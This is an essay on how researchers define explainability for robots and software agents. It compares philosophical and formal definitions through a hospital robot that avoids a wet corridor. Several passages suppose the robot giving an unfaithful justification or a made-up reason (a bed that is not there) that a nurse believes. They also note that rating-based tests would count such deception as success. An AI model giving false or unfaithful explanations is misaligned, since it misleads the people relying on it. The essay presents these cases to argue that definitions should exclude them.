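# Defining explainability for robots and agents, and the case for not defining it

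## What is to be defined, and what a definition can do

Explainability is a property people want from computer systems whose decisions they cannot follow just by watching them. Roughly, a system is explainable when it or someone else can explain to a person why or how it behaves as it does. People use the word for programs that read medical images, software agents that plan on a user's behalf and robots that move among people. Nobody has produced a definition that the whole field accepts. Researchers have proposed many, some of them mathematical, and a few prefer not to define the word at all.

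### From expert systems to robots

People wanted explanations from computer programs before machine learning, which now prompts most of the demand. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with handwritten rules. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which rules had contributed to a particular diagnosis. This was fairly easy to do because the rules were already readable.

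Deep neural networks took that convenience away. A network's behaviour depends on hundreds of layers and millions of parameters (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*), and training sets those parameters without anyone writing a rule. The paper's count of publications shows that interest in explaining such models spread through the research community only from 2017.

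Most of that work is about how an input led to an output, such as which symptoms produced a diagnosis or which stripes produced the label "zebra". Robots and software agents also pursue goals over time, and the people around them want to know what they are trying to do. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, call the older work data-driven and the newer work goal-driven. Their review of goal-driven work found 62 papers published between 2008 and 2018, including two from 2009 and eighteen from 2018. Many were purely conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with rather simple scenarios. The reviewers also found no shared definitions, which they attributed to the field's mix of machine-learning researchers, roboticists, cognitive scientists and others, each with their own habits.

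### The robot in the corridor

Suppose a robot carries open cups of medicine to a hospital ward. It usually goes down a 10-metre corridor, but today it takes a 16-metre one because the floor of the shorter corridor is wet. A nurse who does not know about the wet floor sees the robot turn the wrong way and asks why.

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use a similar domestic example, in which you ask a robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the fridge. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they split the question "why?" into "how come?" and "what for?". The answer to "how come?" is that your younger brother drank the one in the fridge this morning. The answer to "what for?" is so that you can have a cold drink when you go out later. For the nurse's question, the first answer is that the floor is wet, and the second is that the robot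 is trying to keep the medicine in the cups. She probably needs only the first, since anyone who works on a ward can supply the second.

An explanation is information given to someone to help them understand why or how a system behaves as it does, such as "The short corridor is wet." The person who receives it, here the nurse, is the explainee. Explainability is a capacity, so the robot can have it even when nobody asks for an explanation.

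It is easy to confuse explainability, which is a capacity, with an explanation, which is what a system gives someone. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from a dictionary entry for "explanation" and rework it into a definition of explainability: the details and reasons that a model gives, for a certain audience, to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Read literally, this makes explainability the explanation itself. Shortly afterwards they define an explainable AI as one that produces such details or reasons, which treats explainability as a capacity.

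Such a capacity can fail in several places. Anjomshoae and colleagues adopt a scheme from earlier work that separates three stages of explanation: generation, communication, and reception by the user. The robot in the corridor may have kept no record of what changed its route. It may have the record but no speaker or screen. Or it may announce "traversal cost exceeded on edge 4" to a nurse who doesn't know what an edge is. Whether the robot counts as explainable in this last case depends on whether the definition requires the explainee to understand, and definitions differ on this.

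The sentence about the wet floor is also a local explanation, since it accounts for one decision. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, which for an agent means describing its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Suppose the robot, when carrying open cups, treats a wet floor as worse than six extra metres of travel. From this rule, but not from the local explanation, a nurse can work out that the robot would also have accepted a 14-metre detour, though she can't tell whether it would have accepted one of 30 metres. The rule alone does not answer her question, because she also needs to know that the floor is wet.

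Now suppose the robot replies, "The long corridor is quieter at this hour." That may well be true, but the robot chose the route because the floor was wet, and crowds played no part. The reply is a justification, which gives the nurse a reason to accept the decision but not the reason the robot made it. Faithfulness usually means how closely an explanation matches the process behind the behaviour, so this reply is unfaithful even if it satisfies the nurse.

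An explanation can be faithful and still fail to persuade, as an example from Sakai and Nagai shows. A program that diagnoses influenza and cites joint pain will convince most people, because joint pain fits what they already believe. If it cites a scraped knee, it will convince no sensible adult, even if the scraped knee was an important basis for its judgement. Sakai and Nagai also note that explanations sometimes serve to persuade or distract, and that people commonly believe a robot will not lie. The nurse is therefore likely to take a smooth answer at face value.

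The problem remains if the robot gives no answer. Users who get no explanation make one up, according to Anjomshoae and colleagues, and it need not match anything inside the machine. The nurse might decide that the robot is lost and try to turn it around, toward the wet floor.

### Interpretability and transparency

Many authors use "interpretability" as a synonym of "explainability". Those who separate the two usually take interpretability to mean how far a person can follow the system's own logic. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as active, covering whatever the model does to clarify its own workings. By this distinction, a robot with fifteen short routing rules and no means of answering questions is interpretable but not explainable, since an engineer can read the rules to see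 why it turned but a nurse cannot ask it. A robot that steers by neural network but has a good explanation module might be the reverse. Yet although their paper tries to tidy the vocabulary, it also lists a definition of interpretability as the *ability to explain*, or to provide meaning in terms a human can understand. That sounds much more active.

The meaning of "transparency" also varies between authors. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it as it stands, which is close to interpretability. Other authors use the word for how far a system or its makers disclose how it works, and some of them add that the disclosure must be easy to understand. In the robot papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, transparency and trust were the most common motives for giving explanations. Some authors therefore treat transparency as the goal of explanation,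 even though a system that is transparent in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense hardly needs explaining.

### Four kinds of definition

People who argue over a definition may want it for different purposes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), for example, a lexicographer aims for accuracy and a mathematician for fecundity. The standard for judging a definition depends on its purpose. Four purposes matter for explainability.

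A definition can report usage, as dictionaries do. According to Philosophy Pages, an online reference work, such a definition is more or less correct depending on how accurately it captures what speakers do with the word. Counterexamples therefore count against it. If roboticists regularly call a silent but easily readable robot explainable, a definition that requires the robot to speak misreports their usage. Since usage of "explainability" is inconsistent, an accurate report would probably have to list several senses.

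An author can instead stipulate a meaning for the length of one paper. A stipulation makes no claim about earlier usage, so conflicting usage cannot refute it. But Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, warns that authors who announce a restricted meaning for a familiar word often slip back into the ordinary one, sometimes within a few pages. He names "explanation" as one such word. For example, a paper might stipulate that a robot is more explainable the fewer routing rules it has, and then conclude that nurses will find the more explainable robot easier to understand. The conclusion might be true, but the stipulation doesn't support it, and checking it would require asking nurses.

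A definition can also consist of a test or measurement. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman stated the strong version of this view, that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations. His main example was length. A ruler can measure a table, but measuring the distance to the moon requires timing a beam of light there and back, and Bridgman thought that strictly these were two concepts. He allowed them to share a name if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this position as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but the worry behind it applies to explainability. One researcher might ask nurses to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the robot, while another might ask them to predict its next route and score the predictions. The two tests might rank the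 same robots differently, in which case it would be misleading to report both results as measurements of "explainability".

The remaining job is explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that is useful for some purpose. An explication keeps some central uses of the old word and sets new rules for the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which the International Astronomical Union defined in 2006. Astronomers had found several new bodies resembling the known planets and had no binding rule for classifying them. The Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

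These kinds overlap. Mineralogists define hardness by which materials scratch which. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, counts this as an explication, but it is also a test. He also says an explication is never just a definition. It often includes one, but it also involves settling what the old word meant and checking that the new concept can replace the old one.

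### Carnap's criteria

Carnap set out the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The first step is to make the old concept as clear as is informally possible, by separating its senses and listing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. The second is to introduce the new concept, with explicit rules for its use. Carnap gave four criteria for judging the result, and one of his examples, the everyday word "fish", shows how they work. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* and which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate".

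The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter. Carnap allowed considerable differences, even in clear cases. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but the new concept *piscis* excludes them.

*Exactness* requires the rules for using the new concept to be more precise than the old usage was. The rules do not always need formal logic or mathematics, and those for *piscis* use neither.

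*Fruitfulness.* The new concept should figure in many general statements, which means laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic or mathematics.

*Simplicity.* The definition should be simple, and so should the laws that use it. Carnap ranked simplicity below the other criteria and used it to choose between candidates that already did well on those.

All four are matters of degree. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, makes clear that he did not offer them as a complete list or as necessary and sufficient conditions. A concept has no single correct explication. It can have several for different purposes, and a concept that is already clear enough for the task can stay as it is.

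Carnap's treatment of "confirmation" shows why one might want two definitions. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that *E* makes *H* likely, so that P(*H* | *E*), the probability of *H* given *E*, exceeds some fixed threshold. Or they may mean that *E* adds to the support for *H*, so that P(*H* | *E*) is greater than P(*H*), the probability before the evidence came in. Say a test result raises the probability of a disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the result confirms the disease only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some innocent-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these assumptions hold for one sense and some for the other. "Explainable" could cause similar trouble if a study finds that nurses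 trust robots that are explainable in one sense and a manufacturer then advertises a robot that is explainable in another.

Carnap also observed that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a quantity ("25 degrees"). He did not think every concept had to become quantitative, and he doubted that some psychological concepts have an adequate numerical version. A definition of explainability may likewise sort robots into two classes, rank them or give each a score, but a score is no improvement if it doesn't measure anything.

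The best-known objection to the method comes from Peter Strawson, who argued in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the vagueness of ordinary language often creates the problem, so a sharper question is a gain. That seems right for "planet" or "fish". Strawson's objection has more force for explainability, because the original problem belongs to people like the nurse, who have a clear question and want an answer. A definition could be exact and yield many theorems but have no bearing on whether she gets that answer. Similarity therefore deserves more weight here than in Carnap's zoological example.

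Some cases are clear enough to test a definition against. A robot that tells the nurse, truthfully and in words she understands, that the short corridor is wet should count as explainable, at least for this trip. A robot that stays silent, and whose route even its builders cannot explain, should not. The silent robot whose fifteen rules an engineer can read and the fluent one that blames the crowds are much less clear cases, and a definition that classifies them either way needs to give a reason.

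## Explainability defined by what a person comes to understand

If an explanation is meant to help someone understand, it is natural to define explainability by what that person comes to understand. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, do this in mathematical notation, defining explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic. They cover systems in which people work alongside software agents or robots, such as tutoring programs, self-driving cars and service robots, and focus on agents that use machine learning.

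### Rosenfeld and Richardson's equation

The symbols are easier to follow with an example. Suppose the hospital robot learned to choose corridors from a log of past trips.

- *F* stands for the features, the things the log records about every trip. Here they are whether the short corridor was wet, whether the cups were open, and the hour.
- *R* stands for the records. A single record *r* holds the values for one trip, such as {wet, open, 14:00}. *R* × *F* is the whole training set.
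- *T* stands for the targets, the labels the robot has to learn. Here each label is "short" or "long", the corridor an experienced porter would have taken.
- *L* is the algorithm that predicts the target. Here it is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The tree starts with whether the short corridor is wet. If not, the robot takes it. If so, the tree goes on to whether the cups are open, and the robot takes the long corridor only if they are.
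- *I* is the interpretation, a function that takes *L*, *R* × *F* and *T* and returns a representation of *L*'s logic that a person can understand. Here it prints the tree in English.
- *E* is the explanation, which Rosenfeld and Richardson define as

*E* = *I*(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*)).

A global explanation uses all of *L*, *R*, *F* and *T*. For this robot, it would give both questions in the tree. A local explanation uses one record *r* and one outcome *t*. It would give only today's path through the tree: the floor is wet and the cups are open, so the robot goes the long way.

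Four further terms describe how the interpretation relates to the user and to the algorithm. *Explicitness* is how immediately the intended user can understand what *I* returns. A tree printed in English is explicit for a nurse, but only an engineer would find it explicit if it were printed with conditions like "fl_w = 1". Explicitness also depends on the tree's size. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that large trees are often more accurate than small ones, but that a tree with thousands of rules may be too big for anyone to understand.

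*Faithfulness* is how similar the logic in *I* is to the logic of *L*. The printed tree is entirely faithful, and would be even if it had thousands of rules. Suppose *I* instead returned a shorter rule, "If the short corridor is wet, take the long one." This rule matches the tree in three of the four combinations of wet or dry floor and open or sealed cups, but not when the floor is wet and the cups are sealed. It is a little more explicit than the tree but less faithful.

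A *justification* is a reason to accept the decision, and it need not be faithful. The reply that the long corridor is quieter at this hour is only a justification, because the tree never uses the hour. Rosenfeld and Richardson think ordinary users often need justifications as well as the agent's logic, to reassure them that the decision was right.

*Transparency* requires the interpretation to be explicit and faithful, a condition written as *I* ≃ *L*. The two-question tree is transparent to the nurse. A neural network with a separate tool that approximates its behaviour has an interpretation but is not transparent, however clear the tool's output is.

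### Problems with the equation

These terms are useful and have fewer problems than the equation. But Rosenfeld and Richardson first call explainability an ability and later use the word for the understanding a user has already achieved. In the later sense, the robot becomes explainable only once the nurse has understood something. The meaning of the symbol *E* also shifts. In their table of terms it is an objective, in their text it is something the user creates, and in the equation it is the output of *I*, a function that describes the agent's logic.

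The equation also differs from the text in what goes into *I*. In the text, *I* receives the algorithm, the training data and the targets, but in the equation, *L* takes in the data and *I* receives only the result. If *L* is the finished tree, that result is a prediction such as "long", and nobody could work out the tree's two questions from that word. The equation makes more sense if *L* is the procedure that grows the tree, since its result is then the tree. But Rosenfeld and Richardson describe *L* as the algorithm that predicts the targets, and on either reading *I* does not receive the training data. Writing *E* = *I*(*L*, *R* × *F*, *T*) would at least match the text.

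A more serious problem is that the function has no input for the user. Rosenfeld and Richardson say that two users are likely to reach different values of *E* from the same interpretation, as a nurse and an engineer surely would, but the function gives only one value for each set of inputs. A possible repair is to write *E*ᵤ = *U*ᵤ(*I*(*L*, *R* × *F*, *T*)), where *U*ᵤ stands for what user *u* understands from the interpretation. Most of the difficulty then lies in defining *U*ᵤ, which nobody knows how to do.

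Finally, the symbols suit a classifier better than a robot that plans. Instead of learning from labelled trips, the robot in the corridor could have a map, a destination and a penalty for each stretch of floor, and search for the route with the lowest total penalty. Such a robot has no targets in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense. One could treat its past routes as training data, but the equation would still have no symbol for its goal or for the routes it rejected, and the nurse is asking about a rejected route. Rosenfeld and Richardson limit themselves to agents that use machine learning, so this is a limit of scope and not a mistake, although they list planning systems among the human-agent systems they have in mind.

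### A definition for robots that plan

Sakai and Nagai start from planning. They doubt that the question "What is an explanation?" has a complete answer or mathematical formulation, so they define explainability for autonomous robots by what the robot must be able to do.

In a slightly lighter notation than theirs, a planning algorithm *A* takes a decision space *Π*, which contains the possible states of the world, the available actions and their costs. It also takes constraints *τ*, such as a demand for the cheapest plan, and it returns a policy *π*:

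*A*(*Π*, *τ*) = *π*.

The robot keeps a second set of these, *A*′, *Π*′ and *τ*′, as its estimate of how the user would decide. When the estimated user arrives at a different policy from the robot's, there is something to explain. An explanation *ε* is information that removes the difference when the robot adds it to the user's estimated decision space:

*A*′(*Π*′ + *ε*, *τ*′) = *π*.

In the nurse's case, *Π*′ contains a dry short corridor, so the nurse is estimated to pick the 10-metre route. Once *Π*′ includes the wet floor, she is estimated to pick the 16-metre route, as the robot did. Sakai and Nagai hold that presenting the policy itself does not answer a "why?" question, so "I am taking the long corridor" would not be an adequate explanation.

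They set four requirements. The robot must have a decision space that people can interpret, by which they mean that the user's own planning algorithm could produce some policy from it without failing. The robot must also estimate the user's decision space and way of planning, find the information the user needs, and put that information into words or pictures. The robot encodes the information and the user decodes it, so they write what reaches the user as dec(enc(*ε*)). "Traversal cost exceeded on edge 4" fails because the nurse cannot decode it.

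This definition includes the map, the alternative route and the user, which Rosenfeld and Richardson's equation leaves out. Its weakness is that the robot checks the explanation against its own estimate of the nurse. Suppose she already knows about the wet floor but thinks the cups have lids. If the robot wrongly assumes that she doesn't know about the floor, telling her about it can satisfy the equation and leave her as puzzled as before. Sakai and Nagai recognise this problem. They require the estimates to be close to the user's real decision space and way of planning, but consider a comprehensive estimate very difficult to get.

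The equation also doesn't require *ε* to be true. "A bed is blocking the short corridor" would lead the estimated nurse to the long corridor just as well, even if no bed were there.

### Definitions from requirements engineering

Requirements engineers work out what a piece of software must do before anyone builds it. They use the term "non-functional requirement" for a quality the software must have, such as safety or usability, rather than a task it must perform. If a hospital's contract requires only that a robot be explainable, nobody can check whether the supplier has met the requirement. These researchers therefore define explainability as a statement with blanks that the hospital and the supplier must fill in.

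Bohlender and Köhl (2019) give an early version of this definition in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. In their account, a representation *E* of some information explains *X* to a target group *G* if and only if processing *E* makes any representative member of *G* understand *X*. A system is explainable by some means *M*, with respect to *X* and *G*, if *M* can produce such an *E*.

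Their example is a car navigation system that receives a message about an accident and takes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The raw message log might explain the detour to an engineer, but it is too long and technical for an average driver, who would be better served by an accident symbol on the map. The log and the symbol contain the same information and differ only in how they represent it.

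Later that year, Köhl and others published a fuller version in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, adding two blanks, a context *C* and an aspect *Y* of the thing to be explained. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, restate its condition as requiring that the means *M* be able to produce, in context *C*, an *E* that explains *X* with respect to *Y* to the group *G* in that context. Here is how one might fill in the blanks for the nurse, with a change to each that could change the answer from yes to no.

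| Blank | The nurse's case | A change that could reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System *S* | The robot with the medicine | A robot that keeps no record of its reasons |
| Explanandum *X* and aspect *Y* | Today's route, and why it avoids the short corridor | How the camera recognises a wet floor |
| Target group *G* | Nurses on the ward | Visitors who don't speak the robot's language |
| Context *C* | A quiet morning | An emergency, with no time to listen |
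| Means *M* | The robot's speaker | A broken speaker, and no one else who knows |

So whether the robot is explainable depends on what it must explain and to whom. Bohlender and Köhl expect that particular fields will eventually settle both, and that "explainable" on its own could then be shorthand for a field's standard.

Bohlender and Köhl allow the means of explanation to be something other than the system, such as a manual written by engineers. They call a system self-explainable only when it produces the explanation itself. The silent robot with fifteen readable routing rules is therefore explainable to the nurses if an engineer is available to translate the rules, but it isn't self-explainable. The silent robot whose own builders cannot account for its route isn't explainable to anyone, because Bohlender and Köhl require that someone or something be able to produce the explanation,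 not just that one exist in theory.

The result also depends on who counts as "representative." Bohlender and Köhl use the word so that one driver who cannot read maps does not disqualify an explanation that works for the others. In another of their examples, a deaf driver learns nothing from a spoken explanation, but whether it counts as an explanation for drivers as a group depends on whether a representative driver must be able to hear. A hospital could therefore make its robot explainable to "nurses" partly by choosing which nurses count as representative.

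Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, developed their definition from a review of 229 papers and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. A system *S* is explainable to an addressee *A*, with respect to an aspect *X* and in a context *C*, exactly when there is an explainer *E* who enables *A* to understand *X* in *C* by giving a body of information *I*. The addressee may be one person, so explainability can be judged for the deaf driver in particular. "Enables" is also a weaker requirement than Bohlender and Köhl's "makes", so a robot does not become unexplainable because a nurse hears a good explanation and ignores it.

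Their review also lists what people want explained: the system in general, its reasoning, inner logic, model internals, intention, behaviour, decisions and performance, and what it knows about the user or the world. The nurse wants to know about a decision, while a technician might want the model's internals and a hospital manager might care mostly about performance. Chazette and colleagues conclude that explainability has several complementary definitions rather than a single one. People generate these definitions by filling in the template.

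Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, filled in a similar template for a hospital. A robot and a nurse both go to fetch the same medical kit, and the system predicts with a probability of 0.99 that the robot will get there first. The nurse wants to know why, so that next time she can decide whether to try to get there before the robot. The explanation consists of the main factors, such as their starting positions and speeds and the robot's battery charge.

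This framework has four levels. At the first, a system ignores the need for explanation. At the second, it recognises the need and collects data on the relevant factors, but even with excellent data it might not explain anything to the nurse. The third level adds local explanations, which present the outcome as a sum of the factors' effects, and the fourth adds global explanations of how the factors influence outcomes on average.

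The example also shows that the two definitions use "context" differently, although both write it as *C*. For Bersani and colleagues, the context is what surrounds the system and influences its behaviour, which would include a wet floor. Chazette and colleagues use the word for a situation made up of a person, a system, a task and an environment, in which time pressure and high stakes matter, so it also matters whether the nurse is in a hurry.

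### A false explanation that convinces

Suppose the robot tells the nurse that a bed is blocking the short corridor. There is no bed, but she believes the robot and goes back to work.

Bohlender and Köhl's definition excludes this reply. They use "information" to mean something that cannot be false, whereas a representation can misrepresent, and they see this as the difference between a faithful explanation and a made-up story. They add that it is not enough for a person to think she has understood. The definition also excludes the true remark about the quiet corridor, because an explanation must carry the information needed to understand *X*. The nurse learns something about the corridor from the remark, but not why the robot chose it.

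Chazette and colleagues do not state either restriction, so their definition relies on the ordinary meaning of "understand". That is probably enough, since few people would say that the nurse understands the detour when her account of it involves a bed that isn't there.

The false reply becomes a problem when someone tries to measure understanding, because it would pass tests based on nurses' own ratings even though the definitions are meant to exclude it. Chazette and colleagues say that an advantage of their approach is that it makes explainability measurable, for example by questionnaires or usability tests. But if the nurse rated how well she understood the robot on a questionnaire, the result would count as a success. Bersani and colleagues suggest, as one possible measure, that nurses rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and that the explanations pass if the average exceeds a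 threshold such as 4. A nurse who believes the false reply has no reason to give it a low mark.

Performance tests also have a weakness, since a person could pass one without understanding the problem. Bohlender and Köhl propose checking whether an engineer can find and repair a bug after receiving an explanation of it, but they point out that an engineer who is simply given the repair could also pass.

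### Whether "understand" is clearer than "explainable"

These definitions all explain one contested word with another. Bohlender and Köhl accept that theirs moves the vagueness from "explanation" to "understanding", but they consider understanding much more tangible. They say that computer scientists have an intuition about what it means to understand a system, and that psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied how other people understand things. Bohlender and Köhl also argue that their definition makes clear that someone must study how each group of users understands a system.

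Their last point is their best, because a definition that requires the supplier to find out what nurses understand is more useful than one that lets the supplier decide. Their appeal to intuition is weaker, because a computer scientist's sense of understanding a system may have little to do with what a nurse needs. They also say that if we are the target group, we are the authority on what makes us understand. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that people can feel they have understood when they haven't.

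In his doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, Speith (2023) held that a set of propositions is not an explanation until it increases someone's understanding. He called what a system provides before then "explanatory information". On this view, the robot can give the nurse only explanatory information, which becomes an explanation if it increases her understanding. Speith, who had co-written the 2021 definition with two others, still left understanding itself undefined, as an open research topic.

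*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) defines an explanation as any sequence of observations that leaves the explainee understanding the matter better than before. It considers understanding as a feeling, as the ability to compress information into a short description, as the ability to use that information, and as fitting it into one's existing concepts. The paper argues that when all four are present and the description is accurate, it is hard to deny that someone understands. The bed story gives the nurse the feeling, a short description and a fit with her existing concepts, but it is inaccurate and will be no use to her when she goes to move the bed.

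*Providing personalized Explanations* (2023) uses formal logic to give a stricter account, in which an agent understands an explanation only if she can justify each premise and follow each step of the deduction. Suppose the robot argues that the short corridor is wet, that open cups may spill on a wet floor, and that it therefore took the long corridor. By this account, a nurse who cannot see how the conclusion follows does not understand the argument, which seems right. But neither does a nurse who has no evidence that the floor is wet, which seems too strict, because she may follow the argument and lack only a reason to believe it. Understanding the robot's argument also differs from understanding the robot. If the bed story came with a forged photograph, she might seem to have a justification for every premise and still not understand the robot.

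The account closest to the needs of requirements engineers treats understanding as a set of abilities. Leue and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Speith and others, say that a representative of the target group understands the explanandum if and only if that person has one or more abilities related to understanding it. These abilities range from recognising the content of an explanation to designing something with it. An observer can test an ability, which is hard to do with a state of mind.

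For the nurse, the relevant abilities might be repeating the robot's reason, predicting its route the next time the floor is wet, saying that it would have taken the short corridor if the cups had had lids, and getting it to use that corridor again by having someone dry the floor. If she believes the bed is blocking the corridor, she can repeat the reason she was given and predict the correct route. But she will answer wrongly if a tester asks what would happen with lids on the cups, and she will wrongly expect the robot to use the corridor once she sees it empty.

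Tests of ability can therefore detect a false explanation, but only if they vary the facts that affected the robot's behavior. A tester who also believes the bed made the robot turn might ask only about beds. To choose good questions, the tester needs to know why the robot actually turned, which is easy with a two-question decision tree and much harder with a neural network.

The condition is also too weak as Leue and colleagues state it. If one ability is enough, the nurse counts as understanding the detour once she can repeat a sentence about it. An engineer using the definition would have to say which abilities the audience needs, perhaps prediction for the nurse and repair for a technician. That adds another blank to the template, but it also makes "understand" considerably clearer than "explainable", because two people who disagree about whether the nurse understands can at least agree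 on what to ask her.

### Adding correctness to the definition

Leue and colleagues also revised the template to separate the system that explains from the system it explains, and to give each its own context. In their example, a man tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later his smart-home app sends him a message that the machine was still being cleaned. The failed order and the message happen at different times and involve different systems. This separation also clears up the confusion about the robot's context, because the wet floor belongs to the context of the detour and the nurse's hurry belongs to the context of the explanation. It also lets them define an explanation's timing as before, during or after the event.

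Following work by Chazette, they then loosen the definition so that an explanation only has to contribute to understanding. Their reason is that a single message seldom meets the whole need, and people usually explain things in several exchanges. "The short corridor is wet" can thus be an explanation even if the nurse has to ask a second question about the cups. The drawback is that almost any relevant remark contributes something to understanding.

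Another addition to the definition is a goal, such as winning the user's trust. That goal alone would not exclude the bed story, which might win the nurse's trust efficiently. Leue and colleagues address false explanations in their final version, which defines an explanation as *provably correct* information that *measurably* contributes to a representative's understanding. They call an explanation provably correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context.

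Leue and colleagues support this change with a scenario they devised, in which an ambulance driver asks a traffic-management system for a fast and safe way through a junction. The driver plainly needs correct information, but this shows only that correctness matters to people who receive explanations, not that an incorrect explanation isn't an explanation. They themselves say that these conditions are not necessary for explanations, and include them because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. This is legitimate as an explication in Carnap's sense. A certifier may well want a word that applies only to good explanations, although this makes the ordinary phrase "a wrong explanation" a contradiction.

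The demand for proof causes more trouble. Leue and colleagues believe that engineers can build provably correct models of a system, but they concede that a completely correct model of the system's context is a problem, since such models idealise. The wet floor is part of the context. The robot might prove from its program that a reading of "wet" sends it down the long corridor when the cups are open. It cannot prove that the floor is wet, because fresh polish may have caused a false reading. "My sensor reports that the short corridor is wet" might therefore pass, but strictly "The short corridor is wet" would not, even though it was the clearest example of an explanation to begin with.

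Requiring correctness doesn't exclude the remark about the quiet corridor either. If the robot's traffic model is sound, the remark may be as provable as anything else the robot could tell the nurse. It fails as an explanation because it doesn't help her understand why the robot turned, so the definition still depends on someone testing what she understands.

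## Explainability defined by what an observer expects of a robot

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, start with what the nurse expected before an explanation, whereas definitions based on understanding concern what she knows after it. A planning robot has a model of its task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, the available actions and their costs. The nurse has her own model of the robot, which may be wrong about any of these. If the robot's plan is also the best one in her model, she has no reason to be puzzled. If it isn't, the robot can choose a plan that suits her model or tell her something that corrects it.

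### Legibility

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to conflate. They called motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Moving as people expect can conflict with making the robot's goal clear early. Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together. People expect the hand to go straight there, but for most of a straight reach it could be heading for either object. If the hand bends out to the right, people can tell early which object it is reaching for, although they didn't expect the bend.

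Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, and they write *C* for the cost she thinks it is keeping down, such as the length of its path. Their predictability score for a whole path is exp(−*C*), so cheaper paths are more predictable. To infer the goal, the observer takes each possible goal *G* and compares the cheapest path to it with the cheapest path that includes what the robot has done so far. The difference is the extra cost, and

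*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−extra cost).

*P*(*G*) is the probability she gave the goal before the robot moved, and ∝ means that she scales the results so that they add up to 1. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole trip, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

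One possible weight is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the length of the trip.

Now suppose the nurse doesn't know where the robot in the corridor is going and thinks the ward and the pharmacy equally likely. The long corridor is the direct way to the pharmacy, so the robot's first turn adds no distance if it is going there, but adds 6 metres if it is going to the ward. If the likelihood of the turn falls as exp(−0.5 × extra metres), it is 1 for the pharmacy and exp(−3), or about 0.05, for the ward. The nurse therefore gives the pharmacy a probability of 1/1.05, about 95 per cent, and is nearly sure that the medicine is going to the wrong place.

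The robot now says, "The short corridor is wet." This makes the long corridor the best way to the ward too, so the extra distance is zero for both goals and the probability of each returns to 50 per cent. She would now expect a robot bound for the ward to take the long corridor, but she still can't tell whether this one is going there. If the robot had said "I am going to the ward" instead, she would have known its goal and wondered why it was going 6 metres out of its way.

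The legibility score shows the same thing. Suppose the routes to the ward and the pharmacy split halfway through the trip, after which the goal is obvious. The first half of the trip has three-quarters of the weight in the score. The silent robot scores 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.29, and the robot that mentions the wet floor scores about 0.63.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their two scores on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some rated, from 1 to 7, how well the motion matched what they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. On this second test, participants averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The direct reach was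 rated 0.8 points higher for matching expectations. Both differences were statistically significant but small, since the type of motion accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

With HERB, the direct reach did not match expectations better than the exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The researchers had assumed a single cost *C*, but the observers evidently did not share one.

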